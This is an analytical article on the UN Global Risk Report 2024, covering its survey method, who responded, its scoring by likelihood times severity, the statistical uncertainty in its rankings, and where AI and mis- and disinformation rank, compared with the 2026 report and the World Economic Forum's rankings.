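# The UN Global Risk Report 2024 and Its AI Risk Rankings

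## What the report is and its part in the Summit of the Future

The UN Global Risk Report 2024 is the United Nations' first survey-based ranking of global risks. It reports how 1,111 people in 136 countries, from governments, companies, civil society, universities and the UN itself, judged 28 risks ranging from inaction on climate change to solar storms (United Nations, 2024). One of the 28 is "AI and frontier tech", the report's short label for harms from artificial intelligence and related new technologies. The UN has no official definition of a global risk, but for this project it defined one as an event or condition that would do significant harm to a large portion of humanity and the planet.

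Respondents ranked environmental risks highest and rated inaction on climate change the most important risk. They also rated eleven risks as important but poorly covered by multilateral institutions. Mis- and disinformation (false or misleading information, spread innocently or to deceive) stood out most clearly, and AI and frontier tech was among the other ten.

The 2024 in the title is the year of the survey. The report came out in July 2025, and a second one followed on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). Anyone citing "the UN Global Risk Report" therefore has to specify which report they mean.

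### What a perception survey measures

In a technical risk assessment, analysts start with a hazard and use records, measurements or models to estimate how often it occurs, who is exposed to it and how much damage it would do. Other analysts can check their work. A forecaster assigns a probability to a defined event with a date, and anyone can judge how good the forecast was once that date has passed.

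In its perception survey, the UN asked respondents to rate how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"). A rating of 6 doesn't correspond to a particular percentage, so the answers can't be scored later as probability forecasts. The UN addressed the questionnaire to people with professional experience in risk, but told them that "no specialized knowledge of any specific risk issue is required". All respondents rated the same 28 risks, and answers about AI had equal weight whether they came from an expert on AI or an expert on debt crises.

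The UN defends the method by arguing that perceptions influence what governments and institutions try to do, which priorities they set and which policies people will support. That is a fair reason to collect them, particularly for an organisation whose work consists largely of getting governments to agree. It is also a reason to treat the ranking as a measure of concern, which can change when the hazard has not. In the 2026 survey, for example, ratings for new pandemics and other biological risks fell further than those for anything else. The UN's page for that report mentions the fall alongside the remark that, six years after Covid-19, "attention has shifted", but offers no evidence that a pandemic has become less likely.

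The UN began work on the 2024 report with more than 100 candidate risks taken from over 40 existing reports. Researchers at the University of Denver's Pardee Institute then defined each risk, reviewed the literature on it, estimated its likelihood by 2050 and analysed its potential impact, as the institute's *UN Global Risk Report* describes. The UN used that work to shorten the list but printed none of the likelihood estimates, so readers cannot compare the estimate for AI with the respondents' rating of it.

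The UN survey most closely resembles the one in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), which drew on responses from nearly 1,500 leaders and belongs to a series almost two decades old. The UN survey paid particular attention to the multilateral system, asking both how worrying each risk is and how able multilateral institutions are to spot it, make it less likely and limit the damage. The UN report also contains four scenarios of the world up to 2050, which the UN says are not predictions.

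### Who made it and who paid

According to the report's acknowledgements, the Strategic Planning and Monitoring Unit in the Executive Office of the Secretary-General developed it under the guidance of the Under-Secretary-General for Policy. Writers often credit the report to the UN Futures Lab, the UN's unit for foresight (the structured study of possible futures), but the acknowledgements list the Lab among those who gave "core support", along with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction.

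The correct author for a citation is the United Nations, not the Lab. The confusion is understandable because the Lab wrote the report's scenarios and, according to a United Nations (2026) project document, the Executive Office set up the Lab in 2023. The Lab did not produce the rankings.

The Lloyd's Register Foundation Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk, part of the National University of Singapore, led the design of the survey method behind the rankings and carried out the analysis. Denver assessed candidate risks and later did modelling for the scenarios. Nine UN departments and agencies, including the World Health Organization and the World Food Programme, and the UN's five regional commissions helped list and define the risks. A "red team" of seven named reviewers looked for weaknesses in the method, the scenarios and the drafts. The UN also consulted outside bodies, including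 the World Economic Forum and the reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re.

The governments of Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore paid for the project. The report gives no amounts.

The UN ran a survey on how well institutions such as itself handle risk, and used the answers to argue for more joint action through such institutions. It therefore has an interest in the report's recommendations. The outside analysts and reviewers provide some protection against bias in the UN's favor, and the UN did publish unflattering scores. Even so, a reader can accept the survey figures without accepting everything the UN concludes from them.

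### From proposal to publication

The idea for the report comes from *Our Common Agenda*, a programme of reforms that UN Secretary-General António Guterres put forward in 2021. In it, he wrote that the UN should regularly issue a "Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report". He also proposed the Futures Lab, the Summit of the Future, and an Emergency Platform that the UN would activate in very large crises.

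| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Guterres proposes a regular risk report in *Our Common Agenda* |
| December 2023 to February 2024 | UN bodies hold the consultations that settle the list of 28 risks |
| February to May 2024 | The online survey runs |
| 22–23 September 2024 | The Summit of the Future meets in New York, and governments adopt the Pact for the Future |
| 3 July 2025 | The UN publishes the report |
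| 15 September 2026 | The UN publishes the second report |

The UN told respondents in the questionnaire, posted on 7 March 2024 according to a United Nations (2024) web page, that the report would appear "before the Summit of the Future in September 2024". By September the date had slipped to "Autumn 2024", as given in EEAS's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), an event notice from the European Union's diplomatic service. The report was released on 3 July 2025, more than nine months after the Summit, according to The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, a notice from the group that reviewed the world's handling of Covid-19. The UN gives no reason for the delay in the report, though Guterres concedes in the preface that circumstances had changed since the survey.

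### Whether the survey fed into the Summit

The Summit was the UN's largest attempt in years to renew its own working methods. It produced the Pact for the Future, a long list of commitments on development, peace, technology, future generations and the reform of global institutions. The published evidence does not support the idea that the risk survey's results helped shape the Pact, even though the UN designed the survey with the Summit in mind.

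The finished report cannot have influenced the Summit negotiations because it was not yet public, though unpublished results could have. The survey closed in May, about four months before the Summit, and the data belonged to a project run from the Secretary-General's office. Officials there may well have seen early figures and mentioned them to colleagues or diplomats. But no public document records a briefing for the negotiators, a paper with preliminary findings, or a delegation citing the survey during the talks.

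The one documented presentation of the report was scheduled for a panel discussion at UN headquarters on 21 September 2024, only a day before governments adopted the Pact. The European Commission's *UN Summit of the Future* (2024) lists the panel, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre organised as a side event. Ayaka Suzuki, the director of the unit that developed the report, was on the programme to speak about it, alongside speakers from the World Economic Forum, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Finnish parliament and the Commission.

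EU Policy Lab's *Charting the Uncharted* (2024), a short news article on the event, describes how the UN was preparing its report through a literature review, regional consultations and a survey, and mentions that four scenarios would accompany it. The article includes no rankings or findings, though Suzuki may have said more at the event. Even so, a talk to invited guests and an online audience on the eve of adoption is unlikely to have influenced a text that governments had spent months negotiating.

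In the published report, the UN cites the Pact, an agreement already in force, as support for its new findings. It never states that the survey informed the negotiations. The UN refers to the Pact three times. It calls the eleven vulnerabilities a guide to priorities for the kind of cooperation that governments had already endorsed in the Pact. In the final chapter, it says the findings "reinforce the urgency of improving global cooperation, as envisaged in the Pact". It also ties one of the Secretary-General's commitments to Action 54 of the Pact. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN processes, repeated the sentence about urgency in its summary of the report. A hurried reader could mistake that sentence for a sign that the two texts were developed together.

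Action 54 deals with "complex global shocks", crises that affect many countries and sectors and that no single agency can manage. According to the UN's page on *Action 54(a)*, the task is to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to such shocks. The UN must stay within existing authorities, consult member states and avoid duplicating the work of bodies that already have a mandate for emergencies. This is much more cautious than the Emergency Platform that Guterres proposed in 2021. The Independent Panel was still calling for such a platform, or for a "threats council", after the risk report came out.

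In the report, Guterres commits to finishing standard operating procedures for these shocks by December 2025, "in line with Action 54". The Executive Office was already responsible for Action 54(a), and the first milestone, an internal task team, was due by 30 April 2025, two months before the report appeared, so the work did not come from the survey. Both the risk report and the Emergency Platform come from *Our Common Agenda*, which explains why the survey and the shock procedures fit together in the final chapter.

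### AI at the Summit

The Summit dealt with AI mainly in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments annexed to the Pact. In it, they agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity and each year summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which is much closer to technical assessment than to an opinion survey.

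No public document links these decisions to the risk survey. Guterres had proposed a Global Digital Compact that would cover AI regulation, among other subjects, in *Our Common Agenda*, more than two years before the survey began. In October 2023 he convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and came out days before the Summit.

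The Global Risk Report mentions neither the Compact nor the panel. It does list the UN Global Compact, the UN's network of companies, among the partners that helped prepare and circulate the survey, but that network is unrelated to the digital agreement.

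## How the survey turns opinions into a ranking

The UN chose a list of risks, invited people to rate them, and combined the ratings into two scores. Importance is a risk's likelihood rating multiplied by its severity rating. Preparedness is the average of three ratings of how well multilateral institutions can handle the risk. The UN then compared the two scores to pick out eleven Global Vulnerabilities, its name for important risks that institutions are poorly prepared for. Its choices at each step affected how the risks ranked.

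### Choosing the 28 risks

The UN found more than 100 candidate risks in earlier reports and sorted them into five categories: societal, technological, economic, environmental and political. The Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver then assessed them. To make the shortlist, a risk needed a non-negligible chance of occurring and a significant negative impact on both people and ecosystems. More than 20 technical specialists from UN bodies reviewed the shortlist, and two committees of senior UN officials approved the final 28.

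Because the UN drew on so many earlier reports, it probably didn't miss any widely recognized risk. This approach also favors risks that others had already written about. Respondents could propose missing risks at the end of the questionnaire, but the UN has not published their suggestions.

The final list has seven political risks, six environmental, six societal, five economic and four technological. Some of these risks overlap. "Biorisks" covers outbreaks of disease of any origin, so it includes most of what a respondent would have in mind under "new pandemic". The definition of AI and frontier tech mentions inequality, conflict and misinformation, which are also separate items on the list. Someone worried about AI-generated falsehoods could express that worry under AI, mis- and disinformation, or both. If the UN had split AI into several risks or merged it with cybersecurity, the ranking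 would look different even if respondents held the same opinions.

The list also mixes events that may or may not happen, such as a new pandemic, with conditions that already exist, such as pollution. When respondents rated how likely pollution was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, many were rating something they believed was already happening. Any scale that rewards likelihood favors existing conditions, and the five risks that respondents most often described as "currently occurring" all ranked in the top seven for importance. They may well deserve those places, since present harm is a good reason for concern.

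Survey respondents rated a risk called "Erosion of State Authority", which the UN renamed "State Sovereignty Erosion" in the report. The two names mean different things, because a government can lose control of its own territory while remaining legally independent of other states. The report's definition describes governments failing to fulfil basic functions, which fits the original name better.

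Other surveys divide risks differently. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Perception Survey 2025-2026* (2026) lists 33 risks, so its rankings can't be compared directly with the UN's.

### Who answered

The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. It removed 144 because the respondents had not consented to take part, and 511 because the respondents had completed less than 53% of the survey that followed the demographic questions. Another six were duplicates from member states, which could each submit only one response. The last 14 did not fit clearly into a stakeholder group. The UN kept 13 others that also fell outside the main groups, and does not explain why it treated them differently.

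The incomplete responses matter most, because they made up 29% of all responses the UN received. People who give up on a 25-minute questionnaire may have different views from people who finish it, and the UN reports no comparison between them. The UN also kept unfinished responses that were more than 53% complete, so the number of answers varies by question, and the report does not give those numbers.

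| Group | Who belonged to it | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Member States | Government officials | 83 | 7.5% |
| Civil society | Non-governmental organisations accredited to the UN's Economic and Social Council | 387 | 34.8% |
| Private sector | Companies recognised by the UN Global Compact | 106 | 9.5% |
| Risk experts and academia | Risk specialists in various industries and academics who study risk | 436 | 39.2% |
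| United Nations | Employees of the UN and its affiliated bodies | 86 | 7.7% |
| Others | People outside these groups | 13 | 1.2% |

The 83 government responses cover fewer than half of the UN's 193 member states. The UN web page *Further information on the UN Global Risk Report* describes the other 1,028 respondents as "risk professionals", but only 436 of them belonged to the group of risk experts and academics.

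About 60% of respondents came from groups formally connected to the UN: governments, accredited organisations, Global Compact companies and the UN's own staff. These people probably know more about multilateral institutions than most, which helps them rate those institutions, but they may also have a stake in them. It's hard to tell whether this pushed the preparedness scores up or down.

The UN invited people through academic and professional networks and asked them not to share the link. It did not draw a random sample, and it has not published how many people it invited, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate. The results describe the people who answered and cannot show what the world's risk experts as a whole believe, let alone the public.

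Europe and Northern America supplied 514 respondents (46.3%), although they have only about a seventh of the world's population. Another 219 came from Sub-Saharan Africa (19.7%), 111 from Latin America and the Caribbean (10.0%), 79 from Central and Southern Asia (7.1%), 71 from Northern Africa and Western Asia (6.4%), and 27 from Oceania (2.4%). Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and Indonesia, supplied only 90 (8.1%). The UN describes no weighting to correct for these differences, so European and North American opinion has by far the largest influence on the global ranking.

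### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Besides likelihood, respondents rated how severe the impact of each of the 28 risks would be if it occurred by 2050, again from 1 to 7. The UN's *Risk Explorer*, an interactive guide to the results, defines a risk's importance as its likelihood multiplied by its severity. A respondent who rates a risk 5 for likelihood and 6 for severity contributes a score of 30 out of a possible 49.

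The formula multiplies likelihood by severity, so it gives some very different judgements the same score. An extremely likely harm of moderate severity scores 7 × 4 = 28, and an extremely severe harm that is neither likely nor unlikely scores 4 × 7 = 28. An unlikely catastrophe scores 2 × 7 = 14, while a chronic harm can score 7 × 5 = 35.

Suppose the catastrophe has a 2% chance of killing a billion people and the chronic harm has a 95% chance of killing five million. With these invented numbers, expected deaths are 20 million for the catastrophe and 4.75 million for the chronic harm. The survey would still rank the chronic harm much higher, partly because the severity scale stops at 7. A respondent who thinks a risk could end civilisation can give it only a 7, the same score another respondent might give a very bad financial crisis.

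Researchers have criticised this kind of scoring for years, mostly in connection with risk matrices, which are tables that convert a frequency rating and a severity rating into a level of priority. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that multiplication has no meaning on an ordinal scale, where numbers only show order. On such a scale, 6 is more than 3 but need not be twice as much, because the numbers are labels that could have been chosen differently.

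The order of two risks can depend on how the severity levels are numbered. For example, if risk A gets 4 for likelihood and 6 for severity, it scores 4 × 6 = 24 and ranks below risk B, which gets 5 for both and scores 25. If the UN had instead numbered its seven severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10, to reflect much larger jumps in harm at the top, the same answers would give A a score of 4 × 7 = 28 and put it ahead of B, which would still score 25.

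Krisper also repeats an example from Tony Cox, a leading critic of risk matrices. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the ten-pound leak would get the higher rating, although the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that little research had checked whether risk matrices improve decisions. According to a summary by the risk practitioner Talbot (2018), Cox found that they can do worse than random choice when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. Global risks plausibly follow that pattern, since asteroid strikes are rare and potentially catastrophic, while a lot of pollution is constant and less dramatic.

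There is still a case for multiplying. Nobody has comparable data on the probability and severity of 28 risks as different as a debt crisis and a solar storm, and Krisper acknowledges that people value simple ratings most when data are scarce. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends a matrix as a screening tool to help decide which problems to treat first. Talbot agrees with most of the criticism but argues that it applies to poorly defined matrices that people study without the information behind them. The method seems reasonable for roughly sorting risks into those that deserve a closer look and those that can wait. The UN goes somewhat further when it presents its findings as "important pointers for prioritizing action".

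The multiplication itself also does less damage to averages than to individual answers. For a likelihood L and a severity S,

L × S = ((L + S) / 2)² − ((L − S) / 2)²

Because the survey multiplies the two ratings, a risk's score depends mostly on their average unless they are far apart. A risk with averages of 6.5 and 5.5 scores 35.75, and a risk with 6 on both scores 36. If the UN had averaged the two ratings instead, some neighbouring risks would have swapped places, but a risk near the bottom would not have jumped to the top. The cap on severity and the arbitrary spacing of the levels are more serious problems, and averaging over a thousand people doesn't remove them.

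Respondents rated the likelihood that a risk would harm "a large portion of humanity", so the likelihood rating already partly reflects severity. A risk that usually affects few people can score lower on both likelihood and severity, so multiplying the two ratings doesn't quite give even a crude estimate of expected harm.

The UN also doesn't specify whether it multiplied each person's two ratings and then averaged the results, or averaged first and then multiplied. If one respondent rates a risk 7 and 7 and another rates it 1 and 1, the first method gives 25 and the second gives 16. The gap would be much smaller with real data, but it could change the order of risks with similar scores.

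To rank the risks another way, the UN asked respondents to choose the five that multilateral institutions should tackle first. It gave each first choice five points, each second choice four, and so on down to one. This avoids the multiplication and makes respondents choose between risks, whereas on a severity scale they can rate every risk as extremely severe. The report describes the calculation but does not print the results. In its 2024–2025 survey, the World Economic Forum instead asked about the likely severity of each risk over one, two and ten years.

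### Rating preparedness

For preparedness, the survey randomly assigned each respondent five of the 28 risks to rate. For each risk, they rated institutions from 1 to 7 on identifying it early, reducing its likelihood and mitigating its effects, and the UN averaged the three ratings.

Equal weighting means that a high rating for spotting a risk can make up for low ratings for dealing with it. Large-scale war scores 4.3 for preparedness, and geoengineering disasters score 4.1. Respondents rated institutions slightly worse at reducing the likelihood of war (4.1) than of geoengineering disasters (4.2), and equally good at mitigating the effects of each (4.0). War scores higher overall only because respondents thought institutions were much better at spotting that risk (5.0, compared with 4.1 for geoengineering disasters).

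One published score, the overall score for mis- and disinformation, doesn't match its parts. The UN gives it as 4.0, but the scores for identification (4.3), reduction (3.4) and mitigation (3.8) average 3.8. Rounding can't explain the difference, but missing answers might, if the three figures come from slightly different groups of people. At 3.8, mis- and disinformation would be the risk institutions are second least prepared for, after space-based events.

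Assigning each person five risks kept the survey short but left far fewer answers per risk. If all 1,111 respondents had finished, each risk would have had about 1,111 × 5 / 28 = 198 raters on average. The real figures are probably lower because some did not finish.

### How precise the scores are

The UN prints no margins of error, and it does not publish how widely the answers varied, which a reader would need in order to calculate them. A rough estimate is still possible with the standard formula for an average:

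margin of error = 1.96 × s / √n

Here n is the number of raters and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If s is 1.5 points for preparedness, a plausible figure on a seven-point scale, the margin with 198 raters is about 0.2 points either way, or about 0.3 for the difference between two risks. Ten of the 28 risks have preparedness scores from 3.9 to 4.2, so the survey can't reliably put those ten in order.

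The importance scores are more precise because everyone rated every risk. Assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error is about 0.7 points. The gap between climate change inaction, at 37.2, and space-based events, at 23.4, is far larger. But the risks ranked third to eighth all score between 34.3 and 35.4, and neighbours differ by at most 0.4 points, which is less than the margin of error.

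Ranks make such small differences look bigger. With 1.3 more points, a risk in 18th place would have risen to about 12th. Xinhua reported changes between the two surveys as numbers of places gained and lost, so a large move may reflect only a small change in score.

The regional rankings are much less reliable. On the same assumption, the margin of error for importance is about 2.5 points in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, 2.8 in Northern Africa and Western Asia, and 4.5 in Oceania. By comparison, the global top ten spans only 4.6 points.

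All these margins cover only chance variation in who answered, as if the UN had drawn its respondents at random. They don't account for the networks it used or the people who dropped out, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Picking the Global Vulnerabilities

The UN plotted the 28 risks on a chart, with importance increasing to the right and lack of preparedness increasing upwards. It shaded an area of high importance and low preparedness, and named eleven risks Global Vulnerabilities. It grouped these into environmental, societal and technological clusters, except for mis- and disinformation, which stood apart.

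The UN gives no numerical cut-off for either score. It describes the vulnerabilities as "a product of" the two scores in a note to the chart, and gives each risk a vulnerability rank in the *Risk Explorer*, but provides no formula in either place.

No formula that favors high importance and low preparedness could have produced this list from those two scores alone, however it weighted them. The proliferation of non-State actors, which includes criminal and terrorist groups, has an importance score of 30.8 and a preparedness score of 3.9. Technology-driven power concentration has scores of 30.8 and 4.1. The UN ranks non-State actors one place higher for importance, and respondents thought institutions were less prepared for them, so any such formula would select non-State actors first. The UN selected power concentration and left non-State actors out.

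The report may have looked for groups of similar risks that sat close together on the chart. Power concentration lies next to AI and frontier tech, and both are technological. Non-State actors belong to the societal category but lie some distance from the societal cluster of pandemics, biorisks and mass movement of people. Grouping risks like this would be a reasonable way to organise a discussion, but it doesn't measure vulnerability.

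The UN isn't entirely consistent about the list either. In its chapter on scenarios, it leaves large-scale pollution out of the environmental cluster, which would make ten vulnerabilities.

One way to test the selection is to multiply each risk's importance score by 8 minus its preparedness score, so that important risks with poor preparedness rank highest. This isn't the UN's formula, but it follows the same reasoning. The top 13 risks are then the UN's eleven plus non-State actors, in fourth place, and large-scale war, in eleventh. The table gives the scores for non-State actors and for the risks in tenth to sixteenth place.

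| Risk | Importance | Preparedness | Test score | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation of non-State actors | 30.8 | 3.9 | 126.3 | No |
| AI and frontier tech | 31.0 | 4.1 | 120.9 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 | 120.6 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 | 4.1 | 120.1 | Yes |
| Biorisks | 32.3 | 4.3 | 119.5 | Yes |
| Climate change inaction | 37.2 | 4.8 | 119.0 | No |
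| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 | 118.2 | No |
| Rise in inequalities | 34.7 | 4.6 | 118.0 | No |

The UN's list broadly matches its data, with mis- and disinformation well ahead at a test score of 141.6. The lower end is much less certain. The estimated margin of error in preparedness is 0.2, which is enough to move a test score by six or seven points, and the last seven risks in the table are within three points of each other. AI and frontier tech is one of those seven, and the survey data are not precise enough to show that the world is more vulnerable to it than to large-scale war, which the UN left off the list.

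## Where AI and false information rank

The UN asked respondents about "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies" and, separately, about "Misinformation and Disinformation". Both items are broad. The survey had no separate item for the misuse of AI or for disinformation made with AI, so it has no rank for either.

### What the items cover

The United Nations defined the AI item as the adverse effects on societies and ecosystems, "whether intentional or unintentional", of progress in AI "and related technological capabilities". It gave inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples and said there could be others. The item therefore covers both a criminal who clones someone's voice to steal money and a company whose hiring software rejects qualified women without anyone intending it. None of the UN's examples is an AI system that escapes human control, though the open-ended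 definition could include one.

The item also covers more than AI. The UN gave generative AI as its only example, so some respondents may have thought about quantum computing or gene editing while others thought only about chatbots.

The UN classifies mis- and disinformation as a political risk, and its definition doesn't mention AI or any other technology. The definition covers both a rumour that neighbours innocently pass on and a forged video, whatever tools its maker used.

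Other kinds of AI misuse fall partly under other items. Cybersecurity breakdown includes failures to protect digital systems from attacks and "malicious use". Biorisks include disease outbreaks of deliberate origin, and weapons of mass destruction include biological weapons. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could have expressed that under any of three items. Adding up the scores wouldn't measure AI misuse, because each item also covers much that has nothing to do with AI.

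Some respondents may never have read the definitions. The United Nations questionnaire listed short labels, and respondents had to hover over a label, or tap it on a phone, to see its definition. The UN hasn't reported how many did so.

### The 2024 scores

The table gives the 2024 results for mis- and disinformation and for the three technological risks that the UN named as Global Vulnerabilities. The last row gives averages for all 28 risks. The UN published the preparedness averages, and the importance average is calculated from the 28 published scores.

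| Risk | Importance rank | Importance | Identifying | Reducing | Mitigating | Overall preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis- and disinformation | 3rd | 35.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 (3.8 from its parts) |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14th | 31.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| AI and frontier tech | 17th | 31.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 19th | 30.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
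| Average of all 28 risks | | 31.5 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Mis- and disinformation scored 4.4 points higher than AI for importance, a gap much too large to be due to chance. The three technological risks scored within a point of each other, too close to rank reliably. AI's score is slightly below the average, which suggests that respondents in 2024 considered it a risk of middling importance compared with the others on the list.

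AI's score of 31 suggests that respondents considered it an important risk, since ratings of about 5.6 out of 7 for both likelihood and severity would produce that score. The report gives only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether respondents rated AI higher for likelihood or for severity.

The questionnaire also asked respondents about their fields of expertise, and "information, communications and technology" was one of the options. The UN could therefore have compared technology specialists' ratings of AI with those of other respondents, but it published no such comparison.

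AI's preparedness score is 0.2 below the average, mostly because of a low rating for identifying risks in time. Respondents gave multilateral institutions 4.2 for this on AI, compared with an average of 4.7 across all risks. Only space-based events, cybersecurity breakdown and geoengineering disasters scored lower on that question. Institutions scored 0.1 below average for reducing the likelihood of harm from AI and matched the average for mitigating its effects. The UN explains that international frameworks for AI and several other risks "remain underdeveloped". That may be right, but the survey had no question about the reasons for respondents' ratings.

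Respondents gave mis- and disinformation its weakest rating, 3.4, for reducing its likelihood. This tied with space-based events for the lowest score of any risk. Respondents said the main obstacles to dealing with false information were gaps in data, accountability and communication. The UN broke down these obstacles only for the ten most important risks, so it has no equivalent result for AI.

All the preparedness ratings concern multilateral institutions, so the score of 4.1 for AI does not measure how prepared respondents thought national regulators or the companies that build AI systems were.

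### When respondents expected harm

The survey also asked how soon each risk would do significant harm to a large portion of humanity. Respondents could answer that the harm was "currently occurring" or pick one of four later periods. The first covered the next 1–7 years, the second ran from 8 to 15 years ahead, the third from 16 to 25, and the last began after 2050. They could also answer "don't know". The UN excluded the "don't know" answers from its percentages.

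Mis- and disinformation had the largest share of "currently occurring" answers, at 84%, followed by rising inequalities (77%) and geopolitical tensions (76%). AI and frontier tech had the largest share of "1–7 years" answers, at 42%, just ahead of a new pandemic (41%) and cybersecurity breakdown (38%). With about 1,100 respondents, the margin of error is roughly three points, so AI's lead over a new pandemic is too small to be meaningful.

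The UN charted these results under the title "Risks most likely to occur, by timeframe", with AI as the entry for 2025 to 2031. IISD made a stronger claim in the headline of its summary, which describes AI and frontier tech as top risks for those years.

The data don't support that description. Respondents could choose only one period for each risk, so the 84% who thought false information was already doing harm could not also choose "1–7 years", which left at most 16% who could. Those 84% presumably didn't expect the harm to stop at the end of 2024, and many of them may have considered false information a bigger threat than AI for the whole period to 2031. A risk ranks first in a later period when many respondents expect its serious harm to *begin* then. The survey also had no question about how likely each risk was within each period, as its only likelihood question covered all the years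 to 2050.

Of the respondents, 42% expected AI and frontier technologies to start doing significant harm to a large portion of humanity within one to seven years, the largest share for any risk. The report doesn't include the share who thought AI was already doing such harm, which can't be more than 58%, so readers can't calculate how many respondents in total expected serious harm from AI by 2031.

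### Regions and connections

AI ranked among the ten most important risks in two of the seven regions in 2024: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and Northern Africa and Western Asia. Both had few respondents, so their rankings are uncertain. The United Nations wrote more loosely that concerns about cybersecurity, AI and other frontier technologies made the top ten in "North Africa and Asia", but the top ten in Central and Southern Asia included cybersecurity breakdown and not AI.

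Mis- and disinformation was in the top ten everywhere except Northern Africa and Western Asia. Respondents there must have rated AI as more important than mis- and disinformation, the reverse of the global result.

The UN also asked respondents how risks affect each other. For each of their five randomly assigned risks, the same ones they rated for preparedness, respondents named one other risk most likely to cause it, one that would make it worse, and one most likely to result from it. The UN then listed the ten risks with the strongest connections and the main risks each could set off.

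Geopolitical tensions came first with a connection strength of 155. Mis- and disinformation scored 82, the same as rising inequalities, and cybersecurity breakdown scored 77. AI isn't one of the ten risks listed, but it appears once as a possible consequence of another risk.

This is weak evidence that AI has little effect on other risks. Respondents could name only one cause for each risk, so they could easily have left out a technology that contributes somewhat to many problems, because each problem had a more obvious cause. A respondent who saw AI as the second most important cause of disinformation, cyberattacks and inequality would have added nothing to its score. The AI item also overlaps with others on the list, which makes it harder to separate AI from its effects.

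### What changed in 2026

The UN surveyed about 1,300 people in 155 countries for its second report. They answered between February and April 2026, according to People's Daily Online's Arabic-language news article *التعاون متعدد الأطراف وتوحيد الجهود الوسيلة الفعالة للتصدي للمخاطر العالمية* (2026). One of the UN's key findings is that concerns about AI and frontier technologies, "including the risk of power concentration, rose sharply". People's Daily Online likewise reports that technological risks became more important, with AI and frontier technologies at the forefront.

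Neither the UN's summary page nor the news coverage gives the size of the increase or AI's new rank for importance. Readers who need that rank can check the full 2026 report, since the 17th place from 2024 may no longer reflect current opinion.

allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, gives more detail on the regions. "AI-related risks" entered the top ten in Europe and North America, and concern about the downsides of AI and the power of technology companies grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. "AI-related risks" may include power concentration as well as the AI item. If Europe and North America supplied almost half of the respondents, as they did in 2024, a rise in concern there would have had a large effect on the global score.

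AI ranked 24th of 28 risks for preparedness, according to Xinhua. Technology-driven power concentration ranked 22nd, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. The ranks run from best prepared to worst, so AI's 24th place indicates poor preparedness, not a lack of concern among respondents.

In 2024, AI shared a preparedness score of 4.1 with geoengineering disasters and power concentration, and the three took places 21 to 23. AI's position has therefore hardly changed. Its score may still have dropped, since António Guterres wrote in the new report's foreword that respondents see institutions as "less able to act" than before. If the scores of most risks fell together, the ranks would barely change.

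The UN again used 28 risks in the same five categories, but it seems to have changed some of the questions. The news accounts report that 36% of respondents expected large-scale war to harm a large share of humanity within one year. The 2024 questionnaire did not offer that period, since its options went from "currently occurring" to "1–7 years", so the UN probably added an option or redefined one. It also seems to have added a question about funding, because 86% of respondents said funding for risk reduction was inadequate. In 2024, respondents could choose lack of funding only as one of up to two barriers to dealing with a risk.

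A new "within one year" option would make it harder to compare imminence between the two surveys. In 2024, someone who expected a major war the following year had to give the same answer as someone who expected it in seven years. With a shorter option, war could appear more imminent in the 2026 results even if respondents hadn't changed their minds. This could explain some of the increase in concern about war, but probably not all of it. Importance can still be compared if the UN kept the wording of the likelihood and severity questions.

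The coverage of war also shows how easily a rank becomes unclear when its measure is left out. In the UN News story that allAfrica republished, large-scale war "climbed 16 places up the rankings" and now tops respondents' "list of fears". The same story later reports that respondents rated inaction on climate change the most important risk overall. Both can be true only if they refer to different measures. Xinhua specified that war rose 16 places in imminence. The rise can't have been in importance, because war already ranked tenth on that measure in 2024 and could have climbed at most nine places.

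Xinhua's list of large changes in imminence includes cybersecurity breakdown, which rose seven places, but not AI. The reported increase for AI was in importance. A statement that "AI rose in the UN's ranking" therefore needs to specify the measure, as does the statement about war.

### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts, conducted in August and September 2025. They ranked "Adverse outcomes of AI" 30th of 33 risks over the next two years, much lower than the UN's respondents had placed AI. It rose to 5th in the ten-year ranking, which was the biggest rise between the two lists and put AI much higher than the UN's respondents had.

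| Survey | Item | What the rank measures | Period | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 | AI and frontier tech | Likelihood × severity | To 2050 | 17th of 28 |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI | Severity | Two years | 30th of 33 |
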